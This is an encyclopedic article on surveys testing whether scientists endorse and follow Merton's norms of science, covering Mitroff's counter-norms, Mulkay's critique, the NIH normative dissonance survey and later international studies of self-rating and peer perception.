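# Surveys of whether scientists follow Merton's norms of science

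## The norms, the counter-norms and the first attempts to measure them

In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that scientists hold one another to four principles, now called the Mertonian norms. Scientists should share their findings (communality), judge a claim on its merits whoever makes it (universalism), seek knowledge rather than personal gain (disinterestedness), and test every claim, including their own (organized skepticism). Merton called communality "communism", in the sense of common ownership, but later writers mostly dropped the word. Sociologists have argued ever since about whether scientists believe in these principles and whether they follow them. Some have surveyed scientists to find out. *Normative dissonance in science* (2007), by Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries, for instance, uses answers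 from 3,247 US researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

### Merton's four norms

Merton inferred the norms from scientists' customs, their writings on the scientific spirit, and their indignation when someone broke the rules, rather than from a survey. He was writing during the Second World War, and several of his examples come from the Nazi campaign against "non-Aryan" science.

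Merton illustrated universalism with the Haber process, which makes ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Its inventor, Fritz Haber, came from a Jewish family, and Merton pointed out that no Nuremberg decree could make the chemistry stop working. The norm also applies to careers, so only lack of competence should keep anyone out of science. When the Royal Society of London was inclined to exclude John Graunt, a tradesman who did pioneering work on population statistics, Charles II told the Society to admit any more such tradesmen it could find.

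Under communality a discovery belongs to everyone, and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Boyle's law is named after Boyle, but his heirs cannot control who uses it. Merton's example of someone who broke this norm is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. People admired Cavendish's genius but thought him a little selfish, which makes sense only if they believed he owed his results to others. Since credit is all that a scientist can own, scientists fight over who was first, as the partisans of Newton and Leibniz did over the calculus. Competition is therefore part of Merton's account from the start.

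Merton's norm of disinterestedness concerns how the institution of science keeps scientists' motives in check, though readers easily mistake it for a claim that scientists are unselfish. He thought those motives varied widely, and he denied that there was satisfactory evidence that people who enter science have any special integrity. He argued that scientists have more to gain from honesty than from cheating because they answer to fellow experts who can repeat their work, whereas the clients of doctors and lawyers mostly cannot judge the work done for them. He used this to explain "the virtual absence of fraud in the annals of science", though he gave no figures to show that fraud was rare. He did allow that scientists could advance themselves by other means, such as cliques and a stream of trivial publications.

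Merton's remarks on organized skepticism are the shortest. He held that scientists should suspend judgment and examine beliefs by evidence and logic, including beliefs that a church, business or government does not want examined. A biologist who tests the state's doctrine of race as a hypothesis follows this norm and is likely to get into trouble with the state.

These rules help to produce reliable knowledge, but Merton insisted that they are binding also because scientists believe them "right and good". Older scientists teach them by instruction and example, colleagues punish breaches, and in time the rules become part of a scientist's conscience.

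### Two senses of "norm"

A norm can mean what people usually do or what they think people ought to do. If everybody in a department believes in sharing data but nobody shares any, communality is a norm there only in the second sense. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* (Bray and von Storch, 2014) quotes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who says that norms are the standards by which people judge behaviour, not the behaviour itself.

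Merton's claim was mainly about ideals, and one of his arguments depends on this. In 1914 ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Haber and Max Planck, signed a wartime manifesto, and in the quarrel that followed scientists accused colleagues on the enemy side of bias, dishonesty and incompetence. Merton argued that the quarrel reaffirmed the norm of universalism even while breaking it, because people see national bias as a disgrace rather than as patriotism only if they already think that nationality should not matter in science.

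The argument is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test. If a breach can count as evidence for a norm, bad conduct cannot show that scientists do not hold it, so researchers have to ask them what they think is right. Bad conduct does count against Merton's other claim, that scrutiny by peers keeps behaviour close to the ideal. A survey testing both claims therefore needs one set of questions about what scientists think is right and another about what they do. *Why researchers cut corners*, a recent survey, asked respondents how often researchers in their field *should* behave in various ways, on a scale from "never" to "always". Without the word "should", the same questions would measure how respondents think researchers in their field behave.

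### Mitroff and the moon scientists

The first detailed evidence against the view that scientists simply follow Merton's norms came from the Apollo programme. For *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 of the most prestigious scientists studying the lunar rocks, each of them four times, between missions from Apollo 11 to Apollo 16. The American Institute of Physics, which keeps the tapes, counts 43 interviewees, including the chemist Harold Urey and the astronomer Thomas Gold, in *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists, 1969-1972* (2008).

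The timing gave Mitroff something close to a natural experiment, because many of the scientists had publicly committed themselves to theories about where the moon came from before the first landing returned any rocks. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, a report on work that NASA partly funded, describes how he asked the scientists which colleagues were most attached to their pet hypotheses and least likely to give them up. Three names came up repeatedly, and the same three were also named as the programme's outstanding scientists. Their peers rated them on ten scales, judging them brilliant and creative but also biased and aggressive, and saw virtually no change in their hypotheses over three years.

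The interviewees did not see this as simply a failing. Nearly all laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. "The disinterested scientist is a myth," said one, who added that such a person would probably not be worth much as a scientist. Others said that nobody listens to neutral statements, and that without commitment a researcher would lack the energy to fight the bureaucracy and the physical difficulties of the work. One distinguished lacking objectivity from cheating. He said that a reputable scientist would not knowingly falsify evidence, but would unconsciously give less weight to a result that went against him.

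Mitroff heard about bitter races for discovery and attempts to appropriate other people's work. He argued that secrecy could also be reasonable, because a scientist who keeps a result back for a while avoids a disruptive quarrel over priority and has time to check the result without losing the credit for it. He similarly defended judging the author along with the claim, because nobody can read everything with equal care and it saves time to start with colleagues whose work has proved reliable.

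From this Mitroff concluded that science has two opposed sets of norms and needs both. The university course notes *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023) reproduce his table of six pairs. Two pairs concern rationality and emotion, and in the other four the counter-norms directly oppose Merton's norms. Mitroff called the opposite of communality "solitariness" and the opposite of disinterestedness "interestedness", while the later surveys use the terms secrecy and self-interestedness.

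| Norm | Counter-norm | What the counter-norm means in Mitroff's table |
|---|---|---|
| Communality | Secrecy | Scientists control what happens to their discoveries, and secrecy becomes "a necessary moral act" |
| Universalism | Particularism | Whether others accept a claim depends largely on who makes it |
| Disinterestedness | Self-interestedness | Scientists serve their own close circle of colleagues, not the scientific community at large |
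| Organized skepticism | Organized dogmatism | Scientists believe their own findings with utter conviction and doubt everyone else's |

Mitroff's interviews provide rich evidence, but he spoke to only 42 scientists, who were eminent and worked in an unusual field. One of them told him that lunar physics was not typical of science because theorists had dominated it for so long. Mitroff granted that many of the reasons he heard were rationalisations. The finding about the three committed scientists concerns their reputation among colleagues, not how they handled data. The interviews do establish that accomplished scientists could defend a counter-norm as a good way to work, but not how many scientists would do so, or in which fields.

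### Mulkay's objection

The British sociologist Michael Mulkay, in *Norms and ideology in science* (1976), accepted Mitroff's interview evidence but rejected his conclusion. Mulkay argued that the interviews showed only that scientists talk in terms of both norms and counter-norms. In his view, a norm belongs to an institution only if the institution rewards people for following it, and he found little sign that science does this. Scientists get recognition for results that other scientists can use. Research papers, with their impersonal style, leave out nearly everything about how their authors behaved, so readers could hardly reward good conduct. The quality of scientists' work counts for much, as universalism requires, but Mulkay cited studies in which people at elite universities received more recognition than the quality of their work explained, and in which sex, race and class restricted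 entry to the profession.

His best case is the discovery of pulsars, stars that send out regular radio pulses. When radio astronomers at Cambridge published the first report in 1968, members of rival groups accused them of withholding the discovery. The Cambridge astronomers replied that they had needed time to check it, that a young research student's first achievement deserved protection, and that the press would have got the story wrong. Each side appealed to principles that suited its own interests. Whether or not the Cambridge group had broken a norm, two of its members received a Nobel Prize in 1974, based partly on the discovery.

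Mulkay concluded that the norms and counter-norms are "vocabularies of justification", a stock of phrases from which scientists choose whatever serves them. When they address outsiders, they choose Merton's norms. From the 1870s onwards, for example, American scientists wanted public money without public control, and they argued that the values of science made outside supervision unnecessary. Mulkay called this portrayal of science an ideology, meaning a one-sided description that serves the interests of the people who give it.

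In Mulkay's account, scientists use the norms to make science look good, so a questionnaire that asks only about ideals may collect nothing except this ideology. Asking separately about behaviour helps, because a respondent who endorses communality but reports that colleagues hoard their results is not making science look good. If a great many respondents answer this way, the ideals cannot be public relations alone. It also helps to ask about each counter-norm separately, since respondents can then endorse both a norm and its counter-norm, as Mitroff would expect many of them to do.

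But much of Mulkay's objection still holds. Ticking a box is still a verbal formulation, and respondents give up nothing by doing it. Answers about ideals or conduct can't show that keeping a norm helps anyone's career. A general question will also miss what happened over the pulsars, where the Cambridge astronomers might well have argued for openness if a rival group had made the discovery. If anything, Mulkay would have predicted a wide gap between what scientists endorse and what they do.

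### The first surveys of ideals and behaviour

Mulkay also wrote that none of the studies up to 1976 that measured scientists' agreement with statements of the norms had found any strong general commitment. Later surveys did find it, using a method that Bray and von Storch trace to Anderson, Karen Seashore Louis and their colleagues. Researchers write statements about concrete behaviour that fall under a norm or a counter-norm and ask how far respondents subscribe to them. Asking scientists directly whether they believe in universalism is of little use, because people tend not to notice the rules of their own culture. Bray and von Storch, who used the method themselves, concede that it captures only part of something as complex as a norm. Some statements also prove unusable in practice. The survey in *Why researchers cut corners* had five statements for each of Merton's four norms, but a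 factor analysis, which checks whether answers to related statements rise and fall together, left only ten of the twenty usable. Those ten formed scales for communality, universalism and organized skepticism, but disinterestedness did not form a scale of its own.

In 1994 Anderson and Louis published an analysis of a nationwide US survey of doctoral students in chemistry, civil engineering, microbiology and sociology. To learn where students get their views, they related endorsement of norms and counter-norms to the structure and climate of the student's department and the mentoring the student had received. They found substantial ambivalence about the traditional norms, and significant differences between what US and international students endorsed. These differences count against the view that the norms belong to science wherever people practise it, but less against Merton's view, since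 he held that scientists learn the norms from those around them and that the wider culture can work against them.

Anderson returned to the subject in 2000 with two national surveys of 4,000 faculty and doctoral students in the same four disciplines. Both groups strongly endorsed the traditional norms but were more likely to see the counter-norms in the behaviour of their own departments. Many still expressed some ambivalence about the norms, and departmental climate again significantly affected what people endorsed.

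A scientist can strongly endorse a norm and still be ambivalent about it, since they may hold that results should be open and also that a research group is entitled to keep them until publication. The reports about departments are harder to interpret. Respondents were describing people they worked among, which is better than hearsay about scientists in general, but they were not describing themselves. Many reports could therefore concern the same person. In a department of thirty, all twenty-nine colleagues of one scientist known for withholding data could report that behavior.

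## The survey of NIH-funded scientists

Anderson's earlier surveys covered what faculty and students believed and what they saw in their departments. In 2002 Anderson, Martinson and De Vries also asked scientists about their own behaviour, in questionnaires sent to 7,760 researchers with NIH support. The NIH mainly funds biomedical research, but it also supports social scientists who work on health, so the sample was not limited to laboratory biologists.

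### Who took part

The researchers drew separate samples of 3,600 mid-career scientists and 4,160 early-career scientists. Christensen, Freese and Miguel (2019) describe both groups in *What Is Ethical Research?*, a textbook chapter that retells the study in detail. The mid-career scientists had just received their first R01, a large NIH grant that can support a laboratory or research group for up to about five years. Most were probably assistant or associate professors. The early-career scientists had recently received postdoctoral training grants and were perhaps five to ten years behind them.

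*Normative dissonance in science* surveyed 3,247 respondents, of whom 1,768 were mid-career scientists and 1,479 were early-career scientists. The response rates were 52% and 43%, respectively, excluding people whom the questionnaire never reached. It is hard to guess how nonrespondents would have changed the results, because scientists angry about their colleagues' conduct had a reason to reply, while those with something to hide had a reason not to.

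The samples also left out scientists who had sought NIH funding but never received it.

### Twelve statements, three ratings each

The questionnaire contained six pairs of statements about what researchers do. Four pairs set Merton's norms against their counter-norms. The researchers added governance, the principle that scientists should direct science themselves, and quality, the principle that they should judge each other's work by how good it is rather than how much of it there is. In shortened form, the statements were these:

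| Norm | What researchers do | Counter-norm | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communality | Share findings openly with colleagues | Secrecy | Protect their newest findings to get priority in publishing, patenting or applications |
| Universalism | Evaluate research only on its merit | Particularism | Assess new knowledge by the reputation and past productivity of whoever produced it |
| Disinterestedness | Work from a desire for knowledge, not for personal gain | Self-interestedness | Compete with others in their field for funding and recognition |
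| Organized skepticism | Consider all new evidence and ideas, even those that contradict their own work | Organized dogmatism | Spend their careers promoting their own main findings and theories |
| Governance | Direct science through self-regulation and peer review | Administration | Rely on administrators to direct science |
| Quality | Judge peers mainly by the quality of their contributions | Quantity | Judge peers mainly by how many publications and grants they have |

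For each statement, respondents rated how far they personally felt it *should* describe scientists' behaviour, how far it described their own, and how far it described what scientists typically do. The possible answers were "to a great extent" (2 points), "to some extent" (1 point) and "very little or not at all" (0 points).

Because norm and counter-norm had separate ratings, a respondent could give 2 points to sharing findings and 2 points to protecting them.

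### How the scoring worked

Each respondent had two totals for each of the three ratings, one for the six norms and one for the six counter-norms, each from 0 to 12. According to Christensen and colleagues, the researchers treated totals within one point of each other as roughly equal support. If the difference was larger, they counted the respondent as supporting the set with the higher total.

Suppose that a geneticist with a first R01 fills in the questionnaire. She believes in all six norms, though she sees some justification for guarding a new result and for competing with rivals. In her own work she guards her results a good deal and competes hard for grants. She thinks that most scientists do the same, and that they also go by reputation and count papers. Her answers might look like this, with the norm's score first in each cell:

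| Pair | As an ideal | Own behaviour | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communality / secrecy | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Universalism / particularism | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
| Disinterestedness / self-interestedness | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Organized skepticism / organized dogmatism | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Governance / administration | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Quality / quantity | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |
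| Total | 12 / 2 | 9 / 8 | 6 / 10 |
| Result | Leans towards norms | Balanced | Leans towards counter-norms |

The geneticist endorses the norms, describes her own behaviour as mixed, and sees other scientists as leaning against them. If she had given herself just one more point for governance, 2 instead of 1, the totals for her own behaviour would have been 10 and 8, and she would have been counted among those who say they follow the norms.

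The categories also group together people with rather different scores. Someone with totals of 12 and 0 counts as leaning towards the norms, and so does someone with 7 and 5. A balanced respondent may support everything strongly or nothing at all. The percentages below therefore show how many scientists fell on each side, but little about how strongly they leaned.

### Ideals, own behaviour and everyone else

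About 90% of respondents leaned towards the norms as ideals. Another 7–8% were balanced, so very few preferred the counter-norms. Christensen and colleagues suppose that hardly any of these people had read Merton or taken a class on the subject. If so, the result fits Merton's view that scientists pick up the norms from the people around them. Mulkay would also have expected this result.

When respondents rated their own behaviour, 60–70% leaned towards the norms, and more of them than before came out balanced. Mid-career scientists reported slightly more normative behaviour than early-career scientists did. Christensen and colleagues suggest that they may have had longer to absorb the norms, or that a secure job makes it easier to put ideals before self-interest. They add that experienced scientists may instead have learned to lie convincingly. Some people who behaved differently may also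 have left research before they could win an R01. The survey compared two groups at one time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Respondents rated other scientists far less favorably. Only 5–10% thought scientists typically lean towards the norms, while 60–75% thought they lean towards the counter-norms.

At least 60% of respondents leaned towards the norms themselves, and at most 10% thought that scientists typically do, so at least half of all respondents classified themselves more favourably than the typical scientist. By the same arithmetic, at least half endorsed the norms but thought the counter-norms prevailed around them. Later surveys have examined whether they were right about their colleagues.

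Non-response probably does not explain respondents' bleak view of other scientists. About half the sample replied, and 5–10% of respondents saw the norms as prevailing. Even if non-respondents were three times as likely to hold that view, the share across the whole sample would be only 10–20%.

*Normative dissonance in science* also compares scientists by employer. Those at universities reported significantly more normative behaviour than those at for-profit firms. This is unsurprising, because firms need to protect what they hope to sell and often forbid their researchers to publish. Merton had written that communality is incompatible with treating technology as private property. But the comparison is a little unfair to the firms' scientists, because the secrecy statement mentions patenting. A scientist whose employer patents everything must either report a counter-norm or answer inaccurately.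 The difference may therefore reflect the terms of employment and very little of the scientists' character.

### Why the gap might matter

Anderson, Martinson and De Vries used the term "normative dissonance" for the gap between the norms that scientists endorse and the behaviour they report. The gap was largest between respondents' ideals and how they thought other scientists behaved. The researchers argued that this dissonance harms scientists in two ways.

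One is strain. People who believe in one way of working but keep seeing another may become disillusioned or alienated from their work. The other is imitation. For example, a postdoctoral researcher may believe in sharing data but think that everyone else hoards it. She expects that if she shares hers, a rival may publish first and share nothing in return. She can end both the discomfort and the disadvantage by hoarding too. She could do this even if she was wrong about her colleagues, who would then see one more person hoarding data.

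The argument is plausible, but the ratings do not test it. They show that dissonance is common, but the claim that it is a "persistent source of stress" is an inference. To test it, researchers would need to measure stress as well, and preferably follow the same scientists for several years to see whether those with the bleakest view of their colleagues changed their own conduct.

The survey's evidence on imitation is mixed. If scientists gradually conformed to what they thought was normal, one might expect mid-career respondents to report less normative behaviour than early-career respondents, but they reported slightly more. That doesn't refute the argument, since the scientists who suffered most may have left, and those with tenure may have less need to imitate anyone. People can relieve dissonance by changing their conduct or by lowering their standards, but mid-career scientists still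 overwhelmingly endorsed the norms.

### Governance and quality

In *Extending the Mertonian norms* (2010), Anderson, Emily Ronning, De Vries and Martinson looked more closely at what scientists endorse by combining the survey with focus groups in which scientists talked about their work. These were probably the same focus groups, with 51 early- and mid-career scientists, that the four researchers used in *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships* (2007).

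From the focus groups and the survey, they concluded that Merton's list should include governance, as a norm about how scientists make decisions, and quality, as a norm about how they evaluate one another. Both cover cases that the original four norms do not. A hiring committee that counts every candidate's papers without looking at names or universities shows no personal favour, so in that respect it follows universalism, but it breaks the norm of quality. A funding agency whose managers choose every research topic violates governance, even if it expects its scientists to share their results and test each other's claims.

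The case for quality is fairly strong. As Christensen and colleagues point out, a few excellent contributions often drive later progress, and a count of publications does not identify them. Governance is harder to justify. Scientists may well judge research better than administrators do, but the principle also gives scientists more power. The American scientists Mulkay described had used the values of science to argue that outsiders should not supervise them, and governance makes that conclusion a norm. Wide agreement among scientists that they should be in charge is therefore weak evidence that this is good for science.

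In the 2010 analysis, scientists endorsed the norms much more than the counter-norms. A profession as ambivalent as Mitroff described could have endorsed both about equally.

Differences between disciplines followed no clear pattern, except that respondents in physics, mathematics and engineering were at one extreme, according to a passage that Bray and von Storch quote. Early-career respondents in these fields endorsed communality more than other early-career respondents did, and endorsed particularism and self-interestedness less. Bray and von Storch restate this as high support for universalism and disinterestedness, but that does not follow, because someone can reject particularism without strongly supporting universalism.

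The quoted passage also places the mid-career members of this group "higher on individualism", which is not the name of any of the twelve principles. Bray and von Storch take it to mean the opposite of communality. It could also be a slip for universalism, which would mean the reverse, that these scientists were more attached to Merton's norms. It would be unwise to conclude much from this result. The physicists and engineers in the sample also all had NIH funding, and they may differ from colleagues who build things such as telescopes or bridges.

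### What the statements measure

Each principle had only one statement, so the results depend heavily on the wording. Using a single statement also rules out the kind of check that led the survey in *Why researchers cut corners* to drop half its statements. Answers can vary within one norm, too. Bray and von Storch asked climate scientists six questions about communality and found strong support on four, but much more divided answers on the two about credit and property rights.

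Some of the survey's statements differ noticeably from Merton's norms. The one on disinterestedness is about motives, although Merton's norm did not require pure motives. A scientist who wants fame and reports every result honestly would satisfy the norm but would have to give the statement a low rating. Respondents also had to judge the motives of scientists in general, which nobody can observe.

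The counter-norms changed too, and mostly became milder. Mitroff's organized dogmatism included doubting everyone else's findings, but the survey's version only involved promoting one's own, which scientists do whenever they give a talk. Self-interestedness now meant competing for funding and recognition. Everyone in the sample had received NIH support, and the mid-career scientists had just won a large grant, so probably few of them could truthfully have answered "very little or not at all".

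This makes it rather easy for a respondent to be counted as seeing the counter-norms prevail. He might think that scientists follow all six norms to some extent, which gives the norms 6 points. He might also think that to a great extent they guard new results, compete for grants and promote their own work, which gives the counter-norms 6 points as well. If he adds that to some extent they go by reputation and rely on administrators, the counter-norms reach 8. He is then among the 60–75% who see the counter-norms prevailing, although he has described little more than ordinary behavior in a university department.

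The three-point scale adds to the difficulty, because "to some extent" covers both a scientist who once held back a result for a month and one who does so with every other paper.

These problems affect how much normative behaviour the survey found overall. They do less to explain why respondents rated themselves so differently from other scientists, because both ratings used the same twelve statements and the same scale. The wording could account for that gap only if respondents interpreted the statements differently when rating themselves than when rating others. Christensen and colleagues describe how this could happen with communality. Many social scientists keep their work secret until they publish it and then share everything. They may see their own secrecy as a brief stage before openness, but notice a rival's secrecy only while it lasts. Christensen and colleagues consider this explanation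 too convenient to account for the whole gap.

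## Later surveys in other fields and countries, and how well scientists judge their colleagues

The NIH survey covered one country and mainly biomedical research. Surveys in Europe and South Korea suggest that scientists there also endorse most of Merton's norms, though some more than others. There is much less evidence on whether scientists are right to think so badly of one another's conduct.

### Endorsement outside the United States

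The largest of these surveys is the International Research Integrity Survey of 2021, which the European Commission funded. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, Brooker and Allum (2024) analysed answers from 39,699 researchers in 34 countries. The researchers came from all broad fields, including the humanities, and 87% worked in Europe. The organisers drew their sample from researchers with articles in Web of Science, a citation database, so participants did not need to have won a grant.

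Respondents judged five statements on a scale from "yes, usually should" to "no, never should". Three described following a norm. Brooker and Allum used openly sharing new findings with colleagues to measure communality, considering all new evidence to measure organized skepticism, and always publishing scientifically sound findings to measure universalism. They report that "a small majority" of researchers were committed to each norm. The other two statements described breaches of disinterestedness, and the answers to those were less consistent with Merton's norms.

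This small majority isn't directly comparable with the 90% of NIH-funded scientists who leaned towards the norms. The NIH figure is based on total scores, so it can include respondents who were lukewarm about several norms. Brooker and Allum looked at one statement at a time and did not weigh norms against counter-norms. The difference is therefore poor evidence that European researchers care less about the norms than American researchers do.

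In late 2024 some of the same researchers took part in the survey for *Why researchers cut corners*. Its 3,050 respondents averaged 4.72 for organized skepticism, 4.08 for universalism and 3.98 for communality, where 4 meant "often" and 5 meant "always". These scores are high, but people who volunteer for a second questionnaire on research integrity probably care about it more than most researchers do.

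Politics might be expected to strain the norms in climate science. In 2013 Bray and von Storch wrote to 4,491 working addresses collected from journals, research institutes, a mailing list and the contributors to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They received 286 usable replies, a response rate of about 7%. With so few replies from such a mixed list, it is hard to tell whom the respondents represent. The respondents strongly agreed that scientists must publish findings that contradict their own beliefs, and nobody chose the opposite end of the scale.

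About 86% of them were also at least somewhat willing to accept a peer-reviewed paper as accurate simply because it had been published. Bray and von Storch treat this as a question about universalism, but it seems more relevant to organized skepticism. It need not be a serious lapse, since no climate scientist has time to check every paper they rely on.

Macfarlane and Cheng (2008) surveyed academics in several disciplines in Britain for *Communism, universalism and disinterestedness*. According to Bray and von Storch, the survey found substantial support for communality but also a strong wish to protect individual property rights. Among natural scientists, 21% said they were secretive about work in progress, and other disciplines did not differ significantly. Bray and von Storch later describe these academics as tending towards secretiveness, which does not fit well with a figure of about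 one in five.

*The ethos of science and its correlates* (Kim and Kim, 2018) uses a 2007 online poll of 644 South Korean scientists and reports that endorsement of Merton's norms varied with discipline, age and seniority. In Poland, interviewers put ten statements to 801 researchers in 2015 and 2016. Some statements expressed Merton's norms and others the norms of industrial research, for example that whoever pays for research should own the results. The largest group, about a third, accepted Merton's norms and rejected the industrial ones. About a quarter accepted both, and almost a fifth accepted neither. The researchers who accepted both resemble Mitroff's moon scientists, who saw a use for opposed principles.

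### Disinterestedness and the wording of the questions

Disinterestedness often receives the weakest support. Macfarlane and Cheng found it the least popular of the norms they examined, and the climate scientists' answers were widely spread on three of the four questions about it. The questions varied a good deal, however:

| Survey | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Macfarlane and Cheng | Whether personal beliefs and values influenced their own intellectual work | 53% agreed |
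| Macfarlane and Cheng | Whether they linked their research with funding opportunities | 42% did |
| Bray and von Storch | Whether they tried to keep personal beliefs and values out of their work | Most said they did |
| Bray and von Storch | How often they had no choice but to align their research with funding | Widely spread, with much more support for the counter-norm |
| Brooker and Allum | Whether beliefs and values *should* influence intellectual work | A sizeable majority said at least sometimes |
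| Brooker and Allum | Whether researchers *should* change their interests to get funding | A small majority said at least sometimes |

The same person could truthfully give both the British academics' and the climate scientists' answers about beliefs and values, though the two seem to conflict. A scientist may try to keep her values out of her work and know that she does not always succeed.

The questions about funding are also a doubtful test of Merton's norm. A virologist who turned to COVID-19 in 2020 because governments were paying for such work changed his interests to get funding, but few people would think worse of him, and his results could be as honest as anyone's. Similarly, a historian may study slavery because she thinks it was evil and still report the documents accurately. Merton was concerned with scientists who distort or invent results for their own advantage, and none of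 the questions in the table covers that.

The direction of the wording may have further lowered the scores for disinterestedness. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements whatever their content. In the International Research Integrity Survey, agreement counted in favour of the norm for communality, universalism and organized skepticism, but against it for both statements on disinterestedness. The tendency to agree would therefore raise the first three scores and lower the one for disinterestedness.

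The statements used to measure the other norms have similar problems. The 2021 statement on universalism, that researchers should always publish sound findings, does not mention who produced the findings, although Merton's norm was that findings should be judged regardless of who produced them. The statement could just as well measure communality. Even for the statements that *Why researchers cut corners* kept, answers about the same norm were only loosely related, so any ranking of the norms is uncertain.

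The gap between disinterestedness and the other norms is much smaller among members of the public. Schug, Bilandzic and Kinnebrock (2025), in *Endorsement of scientific norms among non-scientists*, surveyed 1,007 German adults. Disinterestedness, measured with six statements, averaged 5.23 out of 7, against 5.35 for communality and 5.43 for organized skepticism. The researchers dropped universalism because answers to its statements were too inconsistent with one another. Respondents who had worked in science or knew a scientist endorsed the norms no more than other people did, once the researchers controlled for factors such as education and interest in science. This counts slightly against Merton's view that scientists learn the norms from one another, since people with no contact with science evidently endorse them too.

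The surveys show that many scientists accept some influence of values and funding on their work, but not that they approve of putting personal gain before the truth.

### Which surveys asked about behaviour

None of these surveys repeated the NIH comparison of scientists' ideals, their own behaviour and the behaviour of others. Brooker and Allum measured endorsement of the norms, and so did *Why researchers cut corners*. Both also asked about questionable research practices, but not whether people lived by each norm.

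Macfarlane and Cheng asked some questions about what respondents did, as the table shows. Bray and von Storch also asked about both ideals and behaviour. Their questions on communality were mostly about what is right, whereas those on organized skepticism were about behaviour, such as how often respondents considered evidence that challenged their own work. The strong support they report for organized skepticism therefore largely reflects climate scientists describing themselves favourably.

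Kardash and Edwards (2012) came closest to repeating the NIH comparison, in a study of 63 student interns and their mentors. The group is too small to establish what scientists in general think, and interns have had little time to learn how scientists behave.

### How much self-flattery would explain

The NIH results conflict in a way that a larger sample would not resolve. Most respondents said they leaned towards the norms in their own work, but at most 10% thought scientists typically do. If the self-ratings are accurate and the respondents resemble scientists at large, then the typical scientist leans towards the norms and nearly all respondents were wrong about this. Either respondents overrated themselves, underrated their colleagues, or had a different group of people in mind as "typical scientists", and more than one of these may be true.

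The best evidence that scientists flatter themselves comes from Sweden. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) invited every doctoral student and every researcher with a doctorate employed at a state-funded Swedish university to take a survey. Of 33,290 invited, 11,050 replied. Respondents read eight rules of good research practice, such as telling the truth about one's research, declaring commercial interests and judging other people's work fairly, and compared themselves with other researchers in their field. About 44% said they followed the rules more than others did, 55% said equally, and fewer than 1% said less.

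Lindkvist and colleagues conclude that researchers have inflated beliefs about themselves, because a majority of a group cannot be better than its median, but only 44% rated themselves better. In a field of 100 researchers where 55 keep good records, 44 keep superb records and one keeps none, all of them could compare themselves correctly with the median researcher and give answers that match the Swedish figures. Self-flattery is still the likelier explanation, because the average self-rating was above the midpoint in all 38 subfields examined, and it would be strange if conduct were this lopsided throughout Swedish research. The figures do not prove it, however.

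A moderate amount of self-flattery would explain part of the NIH result. Suppose that 65% of respondents claimed to lean towards the norms, but that 20% of the sample did so only because they flattered themselves. Only 45% would then really lean towards the norms. If the typical scientist is the median one, that scientist would be balanced at best, and the large majority who did not see the norms prevailing would be right.

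However, most respondents went further and thought that the counter-norms prevailed. For them to be right, more than half of scientists would have to lean towards the counter-norms, including all of the 35% who did not claim to follow the norms, even those who called themselves balanced. The rest, more than 15% of the sample, would have to have claimed to follow the norms while leaning the other way, which would be a lot of self-deception or lying. The NIH format probably also encouraged less self-flattery than the Swedish one, because respondents rated themselves and others separately. Lindkvist and colleagues point out that people tend to put themselves further above average when a single question asks for the comparison.

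Christensen and colleagues argue that respondents' answers about other scientists deserve some trust, because a scientist who withholds results has a reason to deny it in a questionnaire but less reason to protect scientists in general. This is a good reason to expect more honest answers about others than about themselves, but respondents see only part of how other scientists behave. Some may also have a motive to exaggerate others' secrecy, since that makes their own easier to excuse.

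### Whether scientists underrate their colleagues

Social scientists seem to underestimate how many of their colleagues share data or code. Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences*, surveyed economists, political scientists, psychologists and sociologists in 2018 and 2020. They offered published authors $75 or $100 and doctoral students $25 or $40, and 3,257 people responded, 53% of those contacted. Respondents said how often they had posted data or computer code online and estimated what percentage of researchers in their discipline do so. In every discipline, the average estimate was lower than the share of respondents who had posted data or code.

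They also underestimated how many colleagues approved of posting data and of pre-registration (publicly recording hypotheses or planned analyses before a study). Some social scientists who favoured these practices evidently thought fewer colleagues agreed with them than actually did.

Ferguson and colleagues checked some of the self-reports in this survey by searching websites and journal pages for data and registrations posted by a sample of the economists and psychologists. They confirmed more than 91% of the economists' answers and roughly 75–80% of the psychologists'. The psychologists' errors did not run mainly in one direction, whereas boasting would have produced mostly overstatements. Self-flattery therefore cannot explain most of the gap between respondents' reports about themselves and their estimates of others.

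It may still exaggerate how wrong people were. An economist who posted one dataset in 2012 and nothing since counts as having shared data, but a colleague estimating how many economists "publicly post data or code" might reasonably leave her out. The respondents were also authors in much-cited journals and students in highly ranked departments, but they were estimating the behaviour of whole disciplines, where sharing may be rarer. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

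Opinions may also have lagged behind a rapid change. Among scholars who had their doctorates by 2009, the share who had ever used an open science practice rose from 49% in 2010 to 87% in 2020. It is not clear that the norms in the NIH survey had undergone a similar change by 2002.

A more general reason scientists underrate their colleagues is that good conduct attracts little attention. Schug and colleagues make this point about public debates over science, where breaches of norms cause friction and become news. The same could easily happen inside a laboratory. A biologist who asks ten colleagues for materials may remember for years the one who refused, and tell others about it, but think little about the nine who sent what she needed.

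This makes underrating a plausible part of the explanation for the NIH results, particularly for communality. The evidence is harder to extend to the other norms. People can look up whether a colleague has posted data, and she has good reason to publicize it, but they can't look up whether she works mainly from a desire for knowledge or would have judged a paper differently if its author had been less famous.

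### Who the "typical scientist" is

The NIH statements about typical behaviour did not specify a field, a country or a career stage, so respondents could have been thinking of immediate colleagues, rivals, or scientists they had only read about. The Swedish survey suggests that this matters, because 29% of researchers thought their own field followed good practice more than others did, and only 8% thought it did so less. An NIH-funded biologist may therefore think better of biologists than of scientists in general.

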